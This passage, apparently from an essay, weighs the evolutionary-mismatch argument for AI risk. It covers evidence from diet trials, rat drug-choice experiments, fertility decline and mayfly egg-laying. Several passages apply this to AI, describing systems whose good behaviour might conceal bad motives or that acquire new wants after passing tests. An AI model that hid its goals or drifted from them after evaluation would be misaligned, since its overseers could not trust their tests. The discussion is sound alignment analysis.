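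Protein may matter too. People ate the same amount of it on both diets, but it made up 15.6% of the calories offered in the unprocessed diet and 14% in the ultra-processed one. Someone who eats 2,500 calories of the unprocessed diet gets 390 of them from protein, and would have to eat 2,786 calories of the ultra-processed diet to get the same amount. Hall and colleagues estimate that this effect could explain at most about half of the difference in calorie intake.

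All of these explanations fit the extended reading better than the exposed one. The signals that make a person stop eating worked well enough with food that took longer to chew, but they come too late with food that takes less chewing. People could have eaten the extra 500 calories without any hidden desire for them. The participants also ate one diet at a time, so the trial could not show which they would have chosen. On the one day a week they spent in a sealed chamber for measurements, with a fixed menu, they ate almost the same amount on both diets, so the effect must depend on the particular meals or the surroundings.

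Later trials suggest that processing is only part of the explanation. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) gave 55 adults in England two eight-week diets, both following official advice on healthy eating. People lost 2.06% of their weight on minimally processed food and 1.05% on ultra-processed food. Before the trial they got about two-thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food, so a healthier selection of it was enough to make them lose weight. Twelve people dropped out, ten of them during the minimally processed diet, which participants rated lower for flavour.

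In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets whose textures led them to eat one faster than the other. Eating rate affected how many calories they consumed over the two weeks, which supports the explanation based on speed.

The trials are few and have obvious weaknesses. A Japanese trial found a difference of 814 calories a day, but it had nine participants and its diets differed in fibre, according to *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*. Hall's menus also contrasted dishes as different as ravioli and baked cod. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* found nine trials and judged them too flawed and too varied to combine.

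### Drugs and the reward system

*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* cites an experiment in which mice preferred sucralose to sucrose only when researchers stimulated their dopamine neurons along with the sucralose. Sterling (2018), in *Predictive regulation and human design*, explains that the brain releases a pulse of dopamine when an action turns out better than predicted, and the animal then tends to repeat the action.

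Randolph Nesse and Kent Berridge applied this kind of reasoning to drugs in *Psychoactive Drug Use in Evolutionary Perspective* (1997). Pure drugs and direct ways of taking them, such as injection, are new to our species. The drugs act on the reward system without going through the senses, and so falsely signal a benefit to fitness. Sugar has to act through the tongue or the gut to raise dopamine, whereas cocaine raises it directly by blocking the process that clears it away.

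Berridge also distinguishes wanting something (the pull towards getting it) from liking it (the pleasure of having it). The two usually go together, but rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine still lick their lips at a sweet taste while making no effort to eat. Drugs may increase wanting much more than liking, which would explain why some people crave a drug they no longer enjoy. Such a craving would be a formed want, since it grows with use.

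In *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution* (2008), Roger Sullivan, Edward Hagen and Peter Hammerstein object that novelty cannot be the whole explanation. Nicotine and cocaine are toxins that protect plants from herbivores. Human ancestors ate plants containing such toxins, and people have liver enzymes that break many of them down. Selection therefore had a long time to make these chemicals unpleasant, so it is puzzling that people seek them out. One possibility they raise is that people evolved to use plant toxins for their own benefit. If so, Symons may have been wrong to suppose that the Efe who walked for hours to get tobacco were responding to something wholly outside their evolutionary past.

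The objection is strongest for leaves that people chew or smoke and weaker for injected cocaine, because no human ancestor got a pure dose straight into a vein. But this reply to the objection relies on the drug's dose and speed, not on the chemical being new.

Some theories of addiction predict that, after enough doses, an animal should prefer a drug to food that is worth more, and experiments can check this. Suppose an animal keeps an estimate of how good a reward is, and after each experience raises it by half of the dopamine signal, which is the gap between what it got and what it expected. For food worth 10, the estimate goes to 5, 7.5 and 8.75, then levels off at 10. Now suppose a drug is also worth 10 but chemically adds 2 to every signal, and the signal can never fall below 2. The estimate reaches 11.5 after four doses and rises by 1 with each further dose. After thirteen doses it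 is 20.5, and the animal should prefer the drug to food worth twice as much.

### Cocaine or saccharin

In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) tested whether cocaine comes to outweigh everything else. Eight times a day, their rats chose between a lever that injected cocaine into a vein and one that gave 20 seconds' access to a drink. Before choosing, they could try each lever twice.

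| Alternative to cocaine | What most rats preferred |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Cocaine |
| Plain water | Cocaine |
| Water with saccharin, a calorie-free sweetener | Saccharin |
| Water with sucrose | Sucrose |

When rats could choose between cocaine and saccharin, 94% preferred saccharin. In one group, 24 rats had already learned to prefer the cocaine lever while the other lever did nothing. The researchers then connected the other lever to saccharin, and ten days later only two of the 24 still preferred cocaine.

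Another 11 rats first had access to cocaine for six hours a day for 18 days. Their daily intake more than tripled, an escalation researchers regard as a hallmark of addiction, and each rat must have taken hundreds of doses. Once saccharin was also available, none ended up preferring cocaine. If cocaine's value grew without limit, as in the calculation, it should have exceeded saccharin's by then.

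Lenoir and colleagues tested other explanations for the result by increasing the cocaine dose sixfold, delaying the saccharin by up to 18 seconds and requiring more lever presses for either reward, but the rats still preferred saccharin. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* later measured how strong this preference was by requiring more presses for the sweet water, up to 16 times as many as for cocaine, to find the point at which rats chose the two equally often. Cocaine raises dopamine far more than sweetness does, so the size of the dopamine response is a poor guide to what a rat will choose.

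A rat that works for cocaine when the only alternative is nothing shows only that it prefers cocaine to nothing. It may have a craving that overrides everything else, or it may be mildly interested in the only thing there is to do. According to *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models*, most experiments in which animals work for drugs offer no other alternative, and the vast majority of animals turn away from drugs when they have more options.

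### A drug or a companion

Saccharin is an artificial stimulus, so rats that choose it over cocaine might only be preferring one novelty to another. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro and colleagues tested a much older reward, social contact. Their rats could press one lever for methamphetamine or heroin, or another to open a door and spend time with another rat. The rats chose to open the door more than 90% of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine, according to NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019).

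The choice also affected how much the rats wanted the drug later. Some rats stopped taking methamphetamine because they kept choosing company, and others because the researchers took the drug away. The researchers then counted how often each rat pressed the drug lever in half an hour. Among rats that had lost access, presses rose from about 25 on the first day to 38 on the 45th for females, and from about 15 to 32 for males. Among those that had chosen company, presses rose from about 19 to 27 for females and from about 20 to 25 for males, and neither increase was statistically significant. The option of company therefore revealed an existing preference and also seems to have kept the craving from growing.

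A rat alone in a cage with a drug lever has one option its ancestors never had, but it has lost most of the options they did have. An observer who blamed its behaviour entirely on the drug would overlook the missing companion. According to the argument from contraception and sweeteners, adding options should reveal worse motives. In these experiments, however, having few options made the rats look worse than they were, and adding one led to less harmful behaviour.

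Company protected the rats less when the researchers delayed it or punished the rats for choosing it. NIDA's *Hot Off the Press* (2021) describes a follow-up with cocaine, in which rats generally preferred company but differed more from one another when company was delayed or took more effort to get. A few of Lenoir's rats also preferred cocaine throughout. The choice procedure also limited drug use, since it allowed at most ten doses a day, while a rat with free access would take about thirty in the same time.

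Other species may be more vulnerable to cocaine than rats are. Lenoir and colleagues cite experiments in which most monkeys chose high doses of cocaine over food, even while losing a dangerous amount of weight. The food was mostly not very sweet, and in some experiments the monkeys had to work ten times as hard for it as for the cocaine. But in one experiment where both took equal effort, every monkey preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a sugar pellet. Venniro warns that human social life is far more complicated than a rat's, and people often take drugs in company, so they don't have to choose between the two.

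## Contraception, culture and small families

Unlike saccharin or cocaine, contraceptives give no pleasure themselves. People use them when they want to have sex without having a child. Soares's version of the argument relies on the desire for sex, which is far older than condoms. But that desire does not determine how many children people have, since a couple with condoms can still have eight children if they want eight.

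The wish for a small family is harder to explain, because people who act on it choose to have fewer children than they could. If their ancestors had the same wish and lacked only the means, births should have started to fall when effective contraceptives became available. Births should also fall today wherever people gain access to contraception.

### Small families before the pill

Births in Europe fell too early for modern contraceptives to be the cause. Ansley Coale and Susan Watkins (1986) summarised the findings of the Princeton European Fertility Project, which collected figures on births and marriages in more than 600 European provinces. Married couples across most of the continent began to have far fewer children in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. By 1930 the decline had reached poor farming countries such as Hungary and Bulgaria. The contraceptive pill first went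 on sale in 1957, in the United States, officially only to regulate periods.

At first, couples relied mainly on withdrawal and abstinence. Neither needs any equipment, and withdrawal appears in the Book of Genesis. Many Europeans had also long limited births by marrying late or not at all. Fertility began to fall much earlier in France than in England or Germany. In *The Fall in Marital Fertility in Nineteenth Century France*, Wrigley (1985) examines why the French went from limiting births by delaying or avoiding marriage to limiting them within marriage.

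European couples limited their families by making more use of old options, which is a problem for premise 3 because it attributes the departure from reproduction to new ones. Abstinence is an especially difficult case for the argument, because couples who abstained gave up sex to avoid having children.

Coale proposed in 1973 that couples limit births only when they are "ready, willing, and able". Beach and Hanlon (2021) explain in *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition* that ready couples regard family size as something they can choose, willing couples would benefit from having fewer children, and able couples know a method and can use it. In the argument from contraception, ability is the missing condition. But most couples in nineteenth-century Europe probably had some ability already, so a change in readiness or willingness more likely started the decline in births.

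The Princeton researchers found that neighbouring provinces that shared a language often changed at about the same time, even when their economies differed. This suggests that ideas were spreading, though provincial averages can hide differences between towns or households. Withdrawal also fails often, so a better method could still have made a large difference to couples who already wanted fewer children.

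### What the pill changed in the United States

Bailey (2009), in *Momma's Got the Pill*, measured the effect of a better contraceptive method by using accidental differences in the wording of state laws. In the late nineteenth century, most American states passed laws against obscenity. Twenty-four states banned the sale of contraceptives, seven of them with an exception for doctors. Others banned only advertisements for contraceptives or did not mention them. These laws were written decades before the pill existed, but they later made it harder to get in some states than in others. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's ban on using contraceptives in *Griswold v. Connecticut*, and other states soon began to allow sales to married couples.

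Before the ruling, married women in states with sales bans were 25% to 30% less likely to have used the pill than women elsewhere in the same region. They were about as likely to have used some method of contraception, so they do not seem to have been less interested in avoiding births. Between 1957 and 1965, the gap in birth rates between the two groups of states grew by about 8 births a year per 1,000 women of childbearing age. A general difference in attitudes would not easily explain why the gap grew when the pill arrived and shrank after the ruling, when the bans lost their force.

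Many of the births that the pill prevented were births couples had already been trying to avoid. Bailey estimates that in 1955 almost 18% of fertile married women who were not trying to conceive became pregnant within a year. Between 1956 and 1966, annual births per 1,000 married women fell by 32, from 163 to 131. She attributes 13 of the 32 to fewer contraceptive failures and the other 19 to changes in behaviour, such as fewer couples trying for a baby. The proportion of married women trying to conceive fell from 5.6% to 2.9%.

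The pill's share could be larger than 13 out of 32, because reliable contraception may also encourage couples to postpone having children. Bailey adds that better jobs and changing norms gave women strong reasons to use the pill, and she warns against applying her results to other times and places. American births had also fallen sharply in the 1920s, long before the pill.

### Two ways of supplying pills in Bangladesh

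Matlab is a poor rural district of Bangladesh where researchers have recorded every birth and death since 1966. In 1975 a project there tested whether births would fall if pills and condoms were available everywhere. Village midwives, most of them elderly and illiterate, handed out the supplies. Stinson, Phillips and colleagues report in *The demographic impact of the contraceptive distribution project* that contraceptive use peaked at 18% in the first three months and then declined. Fertility was 10% lower than in a comparison area during the first year the project could have affected it, but the difference faded.

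In October 1977 the same research centre began a more ambitious programme in 70 villages. Fieldworkers visited married women at home about every two weeks and offered them advice and a choice of contraceptives, including injections. The fieldworkers were married women from influential local families, with at least eight years of schooling, and they used contraception themselves. Joshi and Schultz (2007), in *Family Planning as an Investment in Development*, found that by 1982 fertility was about 15% lower than in comparison villages, and that the difference lasted until at least 1996.

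Both projects supplied pills, so availability alone can't explain why only the later one had a lasting effect. Joshi and Schultz note that the midwives had no training in dealing with side effects or suggesting other methods. Some women probably wanted to avoid a birth but stopped taking pills that made them feel ill. The fieldworkers may also have persuaded women by example, although years of visits had only a small effect on how many more children women said they wanted.

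The researchers put the programme in neighbouring blocks of villages rather than assigning villages at random. Early records suggest that fertility there was already 8% lower in the year before the programme started. The gap widened to 25% in the programme's first two years, so the earlier difference cannot explain all of the effect.

*Thirty-five years later* (Barham, Champion and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,820 of the women until 2012, when nearly all had finished having children. The table shows the average number of children they had borne. The last column adjusts for other differences between the villages.

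| Women born in | Programme villages | Comparison villages | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938–1949 | 6.66 | 7.20 | 0.52 |
| 1950–1961 | 4.95 | 5.72 | 0.67 |
| 1962–1973 | 3.51 | 4.30 | 0.50 |

The programme reduced births by between half and two-thirds of a child per woman. Over the same period, the average in the comparison villages fell by 2.9 children. Similar services had reached those villages by 1989 and may explain some of that decline, but a lot besides the home visits was changing in Matlab.

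The programme also affected fitness less than the birth figures suggest. Its health workers vaccinated children and treated diarrhoea, and more of the children in programme villages survived. In the two younger groups, the difference in surviving children was therefore considerably smaller than the difference in births.

### Free contraception in Burkina Faso

Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues (2024), in *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility*, ran a randomised trial in rural Burkina Faso. According to J-PAL's *The Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility in Burkina Faso*, the trial included 14,545 households between 2018 and 2021 and tested whether high fertility in the region was due to a lack of contraception or a desire for many children.

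Women who could get free contraception for three years had no fewer births than other women, and the trial was large enough to rule out even a modest effect. Free contraception did not reduce births even when the researchers combined it with measures against three other possible obstacles: overestimating how many children die, hearing only one side of the debate about family size, and giving in to social pressure.

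The effect of supplying contraceptives depends partly on how many women want to avoid a birth. Suppose that 600 out of 1,000 fertile women want to avoid a birth this year, and that 18% of them would conceive anyway, as in Bailey's estimate for 1955. If a third of the 600 switch to a method that never fails, there will be 36 fewer births (200 × 0.18). If only 100 women want to avoid a birth and a third of them switch, there will be 6 fewer.

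American couples in the 1960s resembled the larger group, since many were already trying to avoid births with methods that often failed. Women in Matlab also seem to have had some unmet demand for contraception, but they needed help to keep using a method. In Burkina Faso, either most of the women who would have used free contraception to have fewer children already had a way to do so, or there were too few such women to affect the birth rate.

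If people in Burkina Faso had already wanted small families and lacked only the means, the trial should have shown it, but it did not. The trial covered only three years of women's childbearing lives, so it could have missed women with two children who wanted to stop after six. Still, it is good evidence that people can have a free option to keep their families small and not take it. An explanation of small families therefore has to include why people come to want them.

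### The trial of Bradlaugh and Besant

In England and Wales, the birth rate suddenly began to fall in 1877, in every region and in towns and the countryside. Economic changes such as a growing need for education rarely affect a whole country in the same year, so Beach and Hanlon looked for another cause.

That year the campaigners Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant deliberately got themselves arrested for publishing a book on birth control. The American doctor Charles Knowlton had written it in 1832, and it had been on sale in England for decades without much notice. The prosecution argued that preventing conception was "contrary both to the law of God and the law of man". The jury convicted them, but they won an appeal on a technicality. By then newspapers across the country had reported their argument that married couples had a right to choose the size of their families.

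The trial did not introduce a better method. Knowlton recommended washing out the vagina with a syringe, while Besant recommended a sponge or withdrawal and was wrong about when in the monthly cycle conception was least likely. Pamphlets spread these suggestions, but the newspapers discussed only the morality of limiting births.

Beach and Hanlon compared people of British origin abroad with their neighbours to separate the effect of ideas from that of economic conditions. In Canada, births after 1877 fell by 12% to 13% more in a county with an entirely British-origin population than in an entirely French one. Among individual women within the same county, the extra decline was about 4%. English-language newspapers in Canada had covered the trial, but the researchers found no reports of it in French-language ones. They found similar but smaller differences between married women of British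 and other European descent in the United States, and a similar pattern among white settlers in South Africa.

They also compared 98 English and Welsh districts that gained a newspaper at slightly different times. Births per 1,000 women fell by 2.7 more in districts where a paper opened in the three years to the end of 1877 than in those where one opened in the next three years. The difference shrank and became statistically uncertain after 1882, perhaps because the ideas had reached the other districts by then.

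Newspaper readers could have bought a pamphlet and learned a method from it, so the study cannot rule out an effect of knowledge. Still, the evidence points mainly to readiness in Coale's sense. Beach and Hanlon suggest that many couples already had economic reasons to want fewer children, but Victorian morality stopped them from acting on those reasons.

If they are right, the trial fits the exposed reading better than the Burkina Faso experiment does, because couples already wanted smaller families and public debate made it acceptable to act on that wish. But the wish may have been recent. If a couple wanted three children because schooling had become expensive, it doesn't follow that their ancestors secretly wanted three.

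### Small families on television

Brazil's total fertility rate fell from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991. The government had no policy of reducing births, and for a time it was illegal to advertise contraceptives. Over the same period, the share of households with a television rose from 8% to 81%. Much of the country watched the Globo network's evening soap operas, or novelas.

Families in the novelas were much smaller than their viewers' families. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) examined 115 novelas that Globo showed between 1965 and 1999. Of the main female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one. The researchers then used the fact that Globo's signal reached different parts of Brazil in different years, partly because governments handed out broadcasting licences as political favours.

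Where Globo's signal was available, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was about 0.6 percentage points lower, or 6% of the average, which is roughly the effect of two more years of schooling. Births fell by 8% among women aged 25 to 34 and by 11% among those aged 35 to 44, with no significant effect on women under 25. Women seem to have stopped having children earlier rather than started later. Births did not fall in an area before Globo arrived, which makes it less likely that the network expanded into places where families were already getting smaller.

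Several findings suggest that the novelas themselves, and not just television, affected births. Parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name children after characters in that year's novelas. A rival network that showed Mexican and American programmes had no significant effect on births. Globo's effect was larger for women close in age to the main characters, and in years after a novela about people rising in society.

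The effect is small compared with the halving of Brazilian fertility, so novelas were at most one influence among many. Brazilian women mostly used the pill and sterilisation, which had become more common for reasons unrelated to the novelas. If novelas affected births, they did so by changing how many children some women wanted, which would be stronger evidence for the formed reading than the trial of 1877.

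### Copying people who have few children

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, proposed in 1985 that small families can spread because people copy prestigious people. Those who study longer and marry later tend to have fewer children, but are more likely to become teachers, managers or public figures. Young people see many of these successful adults and may adopt their ideas about family life along with their other habits.

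A preference can spread in this way even if it reduces the number of children. Suppose that 10% of adults want small families and have half as many children as everyone else. Their children make up only 5.3% of the next generation. But suppose they are also three times as likely as others to become teachers, so that they are 25% of all teachers. If children take their idea of a family from their parents 70% of the time and from a teacher 30% of the time, the proportion who want small families will be:

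0.7 × 5.3% + 0.3 × 25% = 11.2%

The preference has become more common in one generation. It would have become rarer if children had learned from teachers less than about 24% of the time.

Natural selection could have favoured copying prestigious people, such as good hunters, because nobody can work out everything for themselves. In most small societies, high-status men also had more children than other men. Prestige would then have been a cue that someone's way of life led to reproductive success. It is a misleading cue in a society where people gain prestige through long education and careers that compete with having children.

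The novelas fit this explanation fairly well, since their characters were often wealthy and viewers named children after them. Glamour alone was apparently not enough, because the imported programmes had no such effect. La Ferrara and colleagues suggest that viewers related more easily to stories set in recognisable Brazilian places. The Matlab fieldworkers, who came from influential families and used contraception, may have had a similar influence, though the programme was not designed to test this.

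Lesley Newson and colleagues (2005) propose that the important change was that people began to talk less with relatives and more with non-relatives. When people have children, their relatives gain in evolutionary fitness, so relatives have a reason to praise parenthood and ask about grandchildren that friends and colleagues lack. In a village, people spend most of their time among relatives. As they move to towns, schools and offices, they hear less encouragement to have children, and over several generations the norm drifts towards smaller families.

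In role-playing studies, Newson and colleagues later found that people gave advice more favourable to reproduction when they imagined advising a relative rather than a friend. However, imagined advice is only indirect evidence. The theory also explains a gradual decline in fertility better than the sudden one in 1877, because British people's contact with their relatives did not suddenly drop that year.

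If Newson and colleagues are right, people do have motives directed at reproduction, contrary to Premise 4, at least when it comes to their relatives. A mother who urges her daughter to have a baby may not care about genes, but she does want grandchildren. On their theory, small families became normal because these motives had less influence on what people heard from others.

### Investing more in each child

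Economists usually explain small families by the cost of children. In 1973 Gary Becker and Gregg Lewis argued that parents choose both how many children to have and how much to spend on each. A couple with 12 units to spend can give six children 2 units each or two children 6 units each. If education becomes more valuable, parents want to spend more on every child, which makes an additional child more expensive, so they would have fewer children even without copying anyone.

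Some evolutionary researchers have suggested that small families might increase fitness in the long run. A couple whose four children each raise two has eight grandchildren. If the couple had only two children, each would inherit twice as much, and if that let each of them raise five, the couple would have ten grandchildren. If modern families worked this way, contraception would not be an example of mismatch, and premise 3 would be wrong.

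Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012) tested this idea with Swedish records. They followed about 14,000 people born between 1915 and 1929, along with their children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren. People who had fewer children did have descendants who got better marks at school, were more likely to go to university and earned more. The advantage was greatest in families that were already well off.

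But those descendants did not have more children of their own, so in Sweden, at least, having a small family made later descendants richer but fewer. The number of children a person had predicted well how many descendants they would have generations later.

Sweden had low child mortality and a generous welfare state for much of this period, so poor children were likely to survive and have families. Wealth might do more to help descendants survive in a poorer country, or during a disaster lasting generations. But the study is strong evidence that small families reduce fitness in a modern rich country, as premise 3 requires.

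It also suggests that some of these parents seem to want successful children, and success used to go along with having many descendants. If so, their behaviour would be an example of the exposed reading, because a long-standing wish for successful children would now lead parents to have fewer of them. Copying could still play a part, since parents who invest heavily in each child have to learn what counts as success and may judge it by the families around them.

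### Learning as a source of mismatch

Copying can cause a mismatch within a single lifetime. Selection may favour a learning rule because the animal's teachers or surroundings are usually reliable, but the rule produces harmful wants when they are not.

Sexual imprinting is a clear example in animals. Young birds of many species learn what a mate should look like from the adults that raise them, as zebra finches do with beak colour. This normally works well, because those adults are nearly always of the same species. In the 1960s and 1970s the German biologist Klaus Immelmann had Bengalese finches raise male zebra finches. As adults, these males preferred to court female Bengalese finches rather than females of their own species.

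In a similar experiment, Keith Kendrick and colleagues (1998) had sheep raise newborn goats and goats raise newborn sheep. The males grew up to prefer females of their foster mother's species and still did after three years among their own kind. The females mostly came to prefer their own species within a year or two. Learned wants can therefore be very persistent in some animals and fairly easy to change in others.

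A male zebra finch learns whom to desire, and what he learns depends on the nest he grows up in. An ordinary male has no hidden desire for Bengalese finches, so a fostered male's preference for them is a new want, which makes this a case of the formed reading. No new object was involved, since both species existed long before Immelmann's experiment. Immelmann changed the bird's early experience, not the range of mates he could choose from.

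The wish for a small family seems to have a similar origin, at least in part. It can spread among people who share a language or watch the same programmes, and it can become common within a generation, which is too fast for genetic change to explain. However, no one has shown that people learn a desired number of children the way a finch learns about mates. Adults keep changing their minds about family size for economic and personal reasons, and the studies of newspapers and television measured births rather than how many children people wanted.

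### What a learned want would mean for the argument

A learned wish for a small family would still be evidence against the idea that people aim to maximise their fitness. Someone with that aim would not give it up because of a newspaper report or a television character. Soares's modest claim therefore still holds, and so does premise 3, with the correction that the departure from reproduction did not require a novel option.

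The evidence gives less support to premise 4, which says that people's motives were never for reproduction and that a lack of options hid this. The enjoyment of sex probably does fit the claim about options, because contraception lets people satisfy an old desire without its usual result. But people who lived before fertility declined need not have had a hidden wish for few children. Many of them may have sincerely wanted large families, as many women in Burkina Faso apparently do, and their descendants learned to want something else.

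This limits what a test with new options could reveal. Suppose someone had offered free contraceptives to a village in 1800 and found that nobody used them to have fewer children. They could reasonably have concluded that the villagers wanted their large families, but not that the villagers' great-grandchildren would want the same if offered the same contraceptives. The same limitation would apply to tests of an AI system that kept learning from people or other systems after the test.

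A learned want is therefore weaker evidence that good behaviour conceals bad motives, but it isn't reassuring, because an agent could pass a thorough test of its present wants and still acquire different ones later. Preventing that would require knowing how it learns and from whom, as well as how it responds to new options.

### Will selection bring back large families?

People who want large families have more children, and children tend to share their parents' preferences about family size, through both genes and upbringing. One might therefore expect small families to disappear eventually, as the descendants of people who had many children replace those of people who had few. The mismatch would then be temporary, as it was for the black snakes whose descendants stopped eating toads.

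Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist (2014) modelled this process. In their model, people acquire lifestyles partly from their parents and partly from others, and these lifestyles affect how many children they have. If a single new lifestyle reduces births, fertility falls at first but later recovers, because people who resist the lifestyle have more children and pass on their resistance. But fertility can stay low if new lifestyles keep appearing quickly, because resistance to one doesn't make people resistant to the next. Similarly, the females in Enquist's earlier simulation never gained a lasting advantage over males whose appearance kept changing.

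Samuel Arenberg and colleagues (2022) are more sceptical about a recovery. They point out that it requires more than children resembling their parents. People with large families must also have enough children to replace themselves, and enough of those children must keep the preference for large families, but either condition can fail.

Suppose that 5% of a population has an average of three children per couple and the other 95% has 1.5. Two children are enough to replace a couple if everyone survives and finds a partner within their own group. If all the children from large families also have large families, that group grows by half each generation. If only 60% do and the rest have small families, the group shrinks by 10% each generation, because 1.5 × 0.6 is 0.9.

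| Generation | Population if all keep the preference | Population if 60% keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 65 | 62 |
| 5 | 61 | 33 |
| 10 | 294 | 13 |

The two populations are almost the same size after two generations, but one then recovers and the other continues to decline. With three children per couple, the high-fertility group grows only if more than two-thirds of its children keep its preference. If its average fell to 2.1 children, more than 95% of them would have to keep that preference for the group to grow.

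The fertility of such groups can fall. The Hutterites, a religious community once known for very large families, have had much smaller ones since the mid-twentieth century. Their population is still growing, so their example does not rule out a recovery, but it shows that a group's past fertility is a poor guide to its future fertility.

The models from Kolk et al. and Arenberg et al. therefore disagree less than they might seem to. In both, large families can return, but learning from outside the family can prevent it. Which outcome occurs depends on how faithfully children inherit their parents' preferences and how quickly new influences arrive, and nobody can measure either of these a few centuries ahead.

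Selection could produce a recovery by favouring, for example, a stronger desire for babies or less interest in what prestigious strangers do. As with the snakes, this would not require a new goal of maximising fitness.

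## Could an observer have predicted these responses?

How well an observer could have predicted that moths would fly to lamps, or that people would have small families, depends on what the observer already knew. Someone who only watches an organism sees what it does with the options it already has. A physiologist also knows what the organism detects and how it responds. An experimenter can give it a new option and see what it does.

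Forecasts also differ in how specific they are. An observer might predict only that a behaviour will stop having its usual result once new options appear. A more specific forecast would also include the kind of thing the organism will respond to, such as anything sweet, and the most specific would include the exact thing, such as sucralose.

Hanson says Yudkowsky and Soares think that an observer could hardly have predicted people's taste for ice cream and sucralose, or their enjoyment of sex with contraception. If so, premise 5 looks worse for AI developers, because knowing how a system works might not help them much more than watching it. But how hard these responses were to predict depends on who is observing and what they are trying to predict.

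### Mayflies on a dry road

Mayflies grow up in water and live only briefly as adults. A female lays a packet of 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, which die unless they land in water. *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) describes six species that emerged from a creek near Budapest, swarmed over the road beside it and laid their eggs on the asphalt.

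The explanation depends on polarised light. Light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel, and daylight reflected from a smooth, level surface vibrates mostly horizontally. Many water insects use this as a cue to find water. The degree of polarisation compares the horizontal part of the light, H, with the vertical part, V:

degree of polarisation = (H − V) / (H + V)

Suppose a surface reflects 8 units of horizontally polarised light and 2 of vertically polarised light. Its degree of polarisation is the difference divided by the total, which is 6/10, or 60%. In a creek, some light also enters the water and comes back out mostly vertically polarised. If this adds 2 horizontal units and 4 vertical ones, the degree of polarisation falls to 4/16, or 25%. Asphalt absorbs the light that enters it, so its reflection stays strongly polarised. A physiologist who knew that mayflies look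 for horizontally polarised light could therefore predict that a dry road might attract them more than a creek.

Kriska and colleagues tested this by laying sheets of different materials on the road and counting the mayflies that landed on a small square of each in 30 seconds. The table shows totals from 24 such counts for one species on an evening in May 1997.

| Surface | Brightness, compared with foil | Degree of polarisation | Mayflies landing |
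|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23% | 55% | 651 |
| Matt black cloth | 24% | 9% | 29 |
| Shiny aluminium foil | 100% | 3% | 12 |
| Matt white cloth | 100% | 3% | 2 |

The black cloth was as dark as the black plastic, so darkness alone did not attract the mayflies. The foil was shiny but reflected almost unpolarised light. On another evening, black plastic drew 530 landings and white plastic drew 10, although both sheets were polyethylene and presumably smelled the same. The swarm followed the black sheet when the researchers carried it horizontally but ignored it when they held it upright, which made its reflection vertically polarised.

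After swarming, mayflies looking for a place to rest settled on all the materials about equally often. The physiologist's forecast therefore applies only to mayflies that are mating or laying eggs.

The road also lay under open sky, which mayflies need for mating, and its warmth prolonged the swarming by about 15 minutes. These may have contributed to the road's advantage over the creek, but they cannot explain why the mayflies preferred some sheets to others when the sheets lay side by side at the same temperature.

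The researchers explained the mayflies' behaviour only after watching them lay eggs on roads for years and seeing them on the black plastic that farmers use. But anyone can now use this explanation to assess a new surface by measuring its polarisation. Egri, Pereszlényi and colleagues (2017), in *How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light*, still attribute the mayflies' mistake to polarisation. Biologists have since added solar panels, dark cars and glass buildings to the list of objects that can deceive water insects.

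A physiologist in 1700 with the same knowledge could have predicted that mayflies would lay eggs on a smooth, dark, level surface near a stream. To predict that the surface would be a road, the physiologist would also have had to foresee what people would build.

### When knowledge of the mechanism misleads

Before these tests, some entomologists thought that mayflies used roads as landmarks for gathering and mating. This explained the swarms but not the eggs, since mayflies do not lay eggs on their landmarks. Others thought that wet roads attracted mayflies by shining like water, but the insects also laid eggs on dry roads. A third theory was that mayflies recognise water by its contrast in brightness with the surroundings. Someone who relied on that theory might have expected the foil to attract mayflies.

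Even someone who knew about polarisation could have predicted wrongly. In 1991 Rudolf Schwind, a leading researcher on how insects find water, suggested that species living in running water might not use polarised light, because waves weaken and distort it. That reasonable inference from the physics would have led a physiologist to predict that creek mayflies would ignore asphalt, but the six species near Budapest evidently used the cue. An observer could also make the opposite mistake and expect yellow fever mosquitoes to find water by polarised light because they grow up in it, when they do not.

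An experimenter could have avoided these mistakes in one evening by testing mayflies with a sheet of black plastic, but would first have had to think of trying it. Someone who tested only foil and cloth would have concluded that mayflies are hard to fool.

Researchers also expected barn swallows to feed their chicks more when they heard cuckoo calls, but the swallows fed them less. Peak shift can help an observer predict the direction of a response, but only if the observer knows which stimuli the animal had to tell apart.

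### Bear fat, honey and salt

Yudkowsky used ice cream as an example of a food with more sugar, fat and salt together than anything in the ancestral environment. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that this was false. Ice cream is about 20% sugar and 10% fat. Honey is 82% sugar, so an equal mixture of honey and animal fat is 41% sugar and 50% fat. A mixture of 30% honey and 70% fat has more sugar, fat and salt than ice cream.

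Yudkowsky conceded the point but thought it made the analogy more meaningful. If people wanted as much sugar, fat and salt as possible, they would prefer the honeyed fat. They like ice cream partly for other reasons, such as its coldness, and he thought nobody could easily have predicted these.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes hypothetical aliens who have studied human evolution. They know that humans need energy and salt, so they predict that humans will want raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, rather than ice cream.

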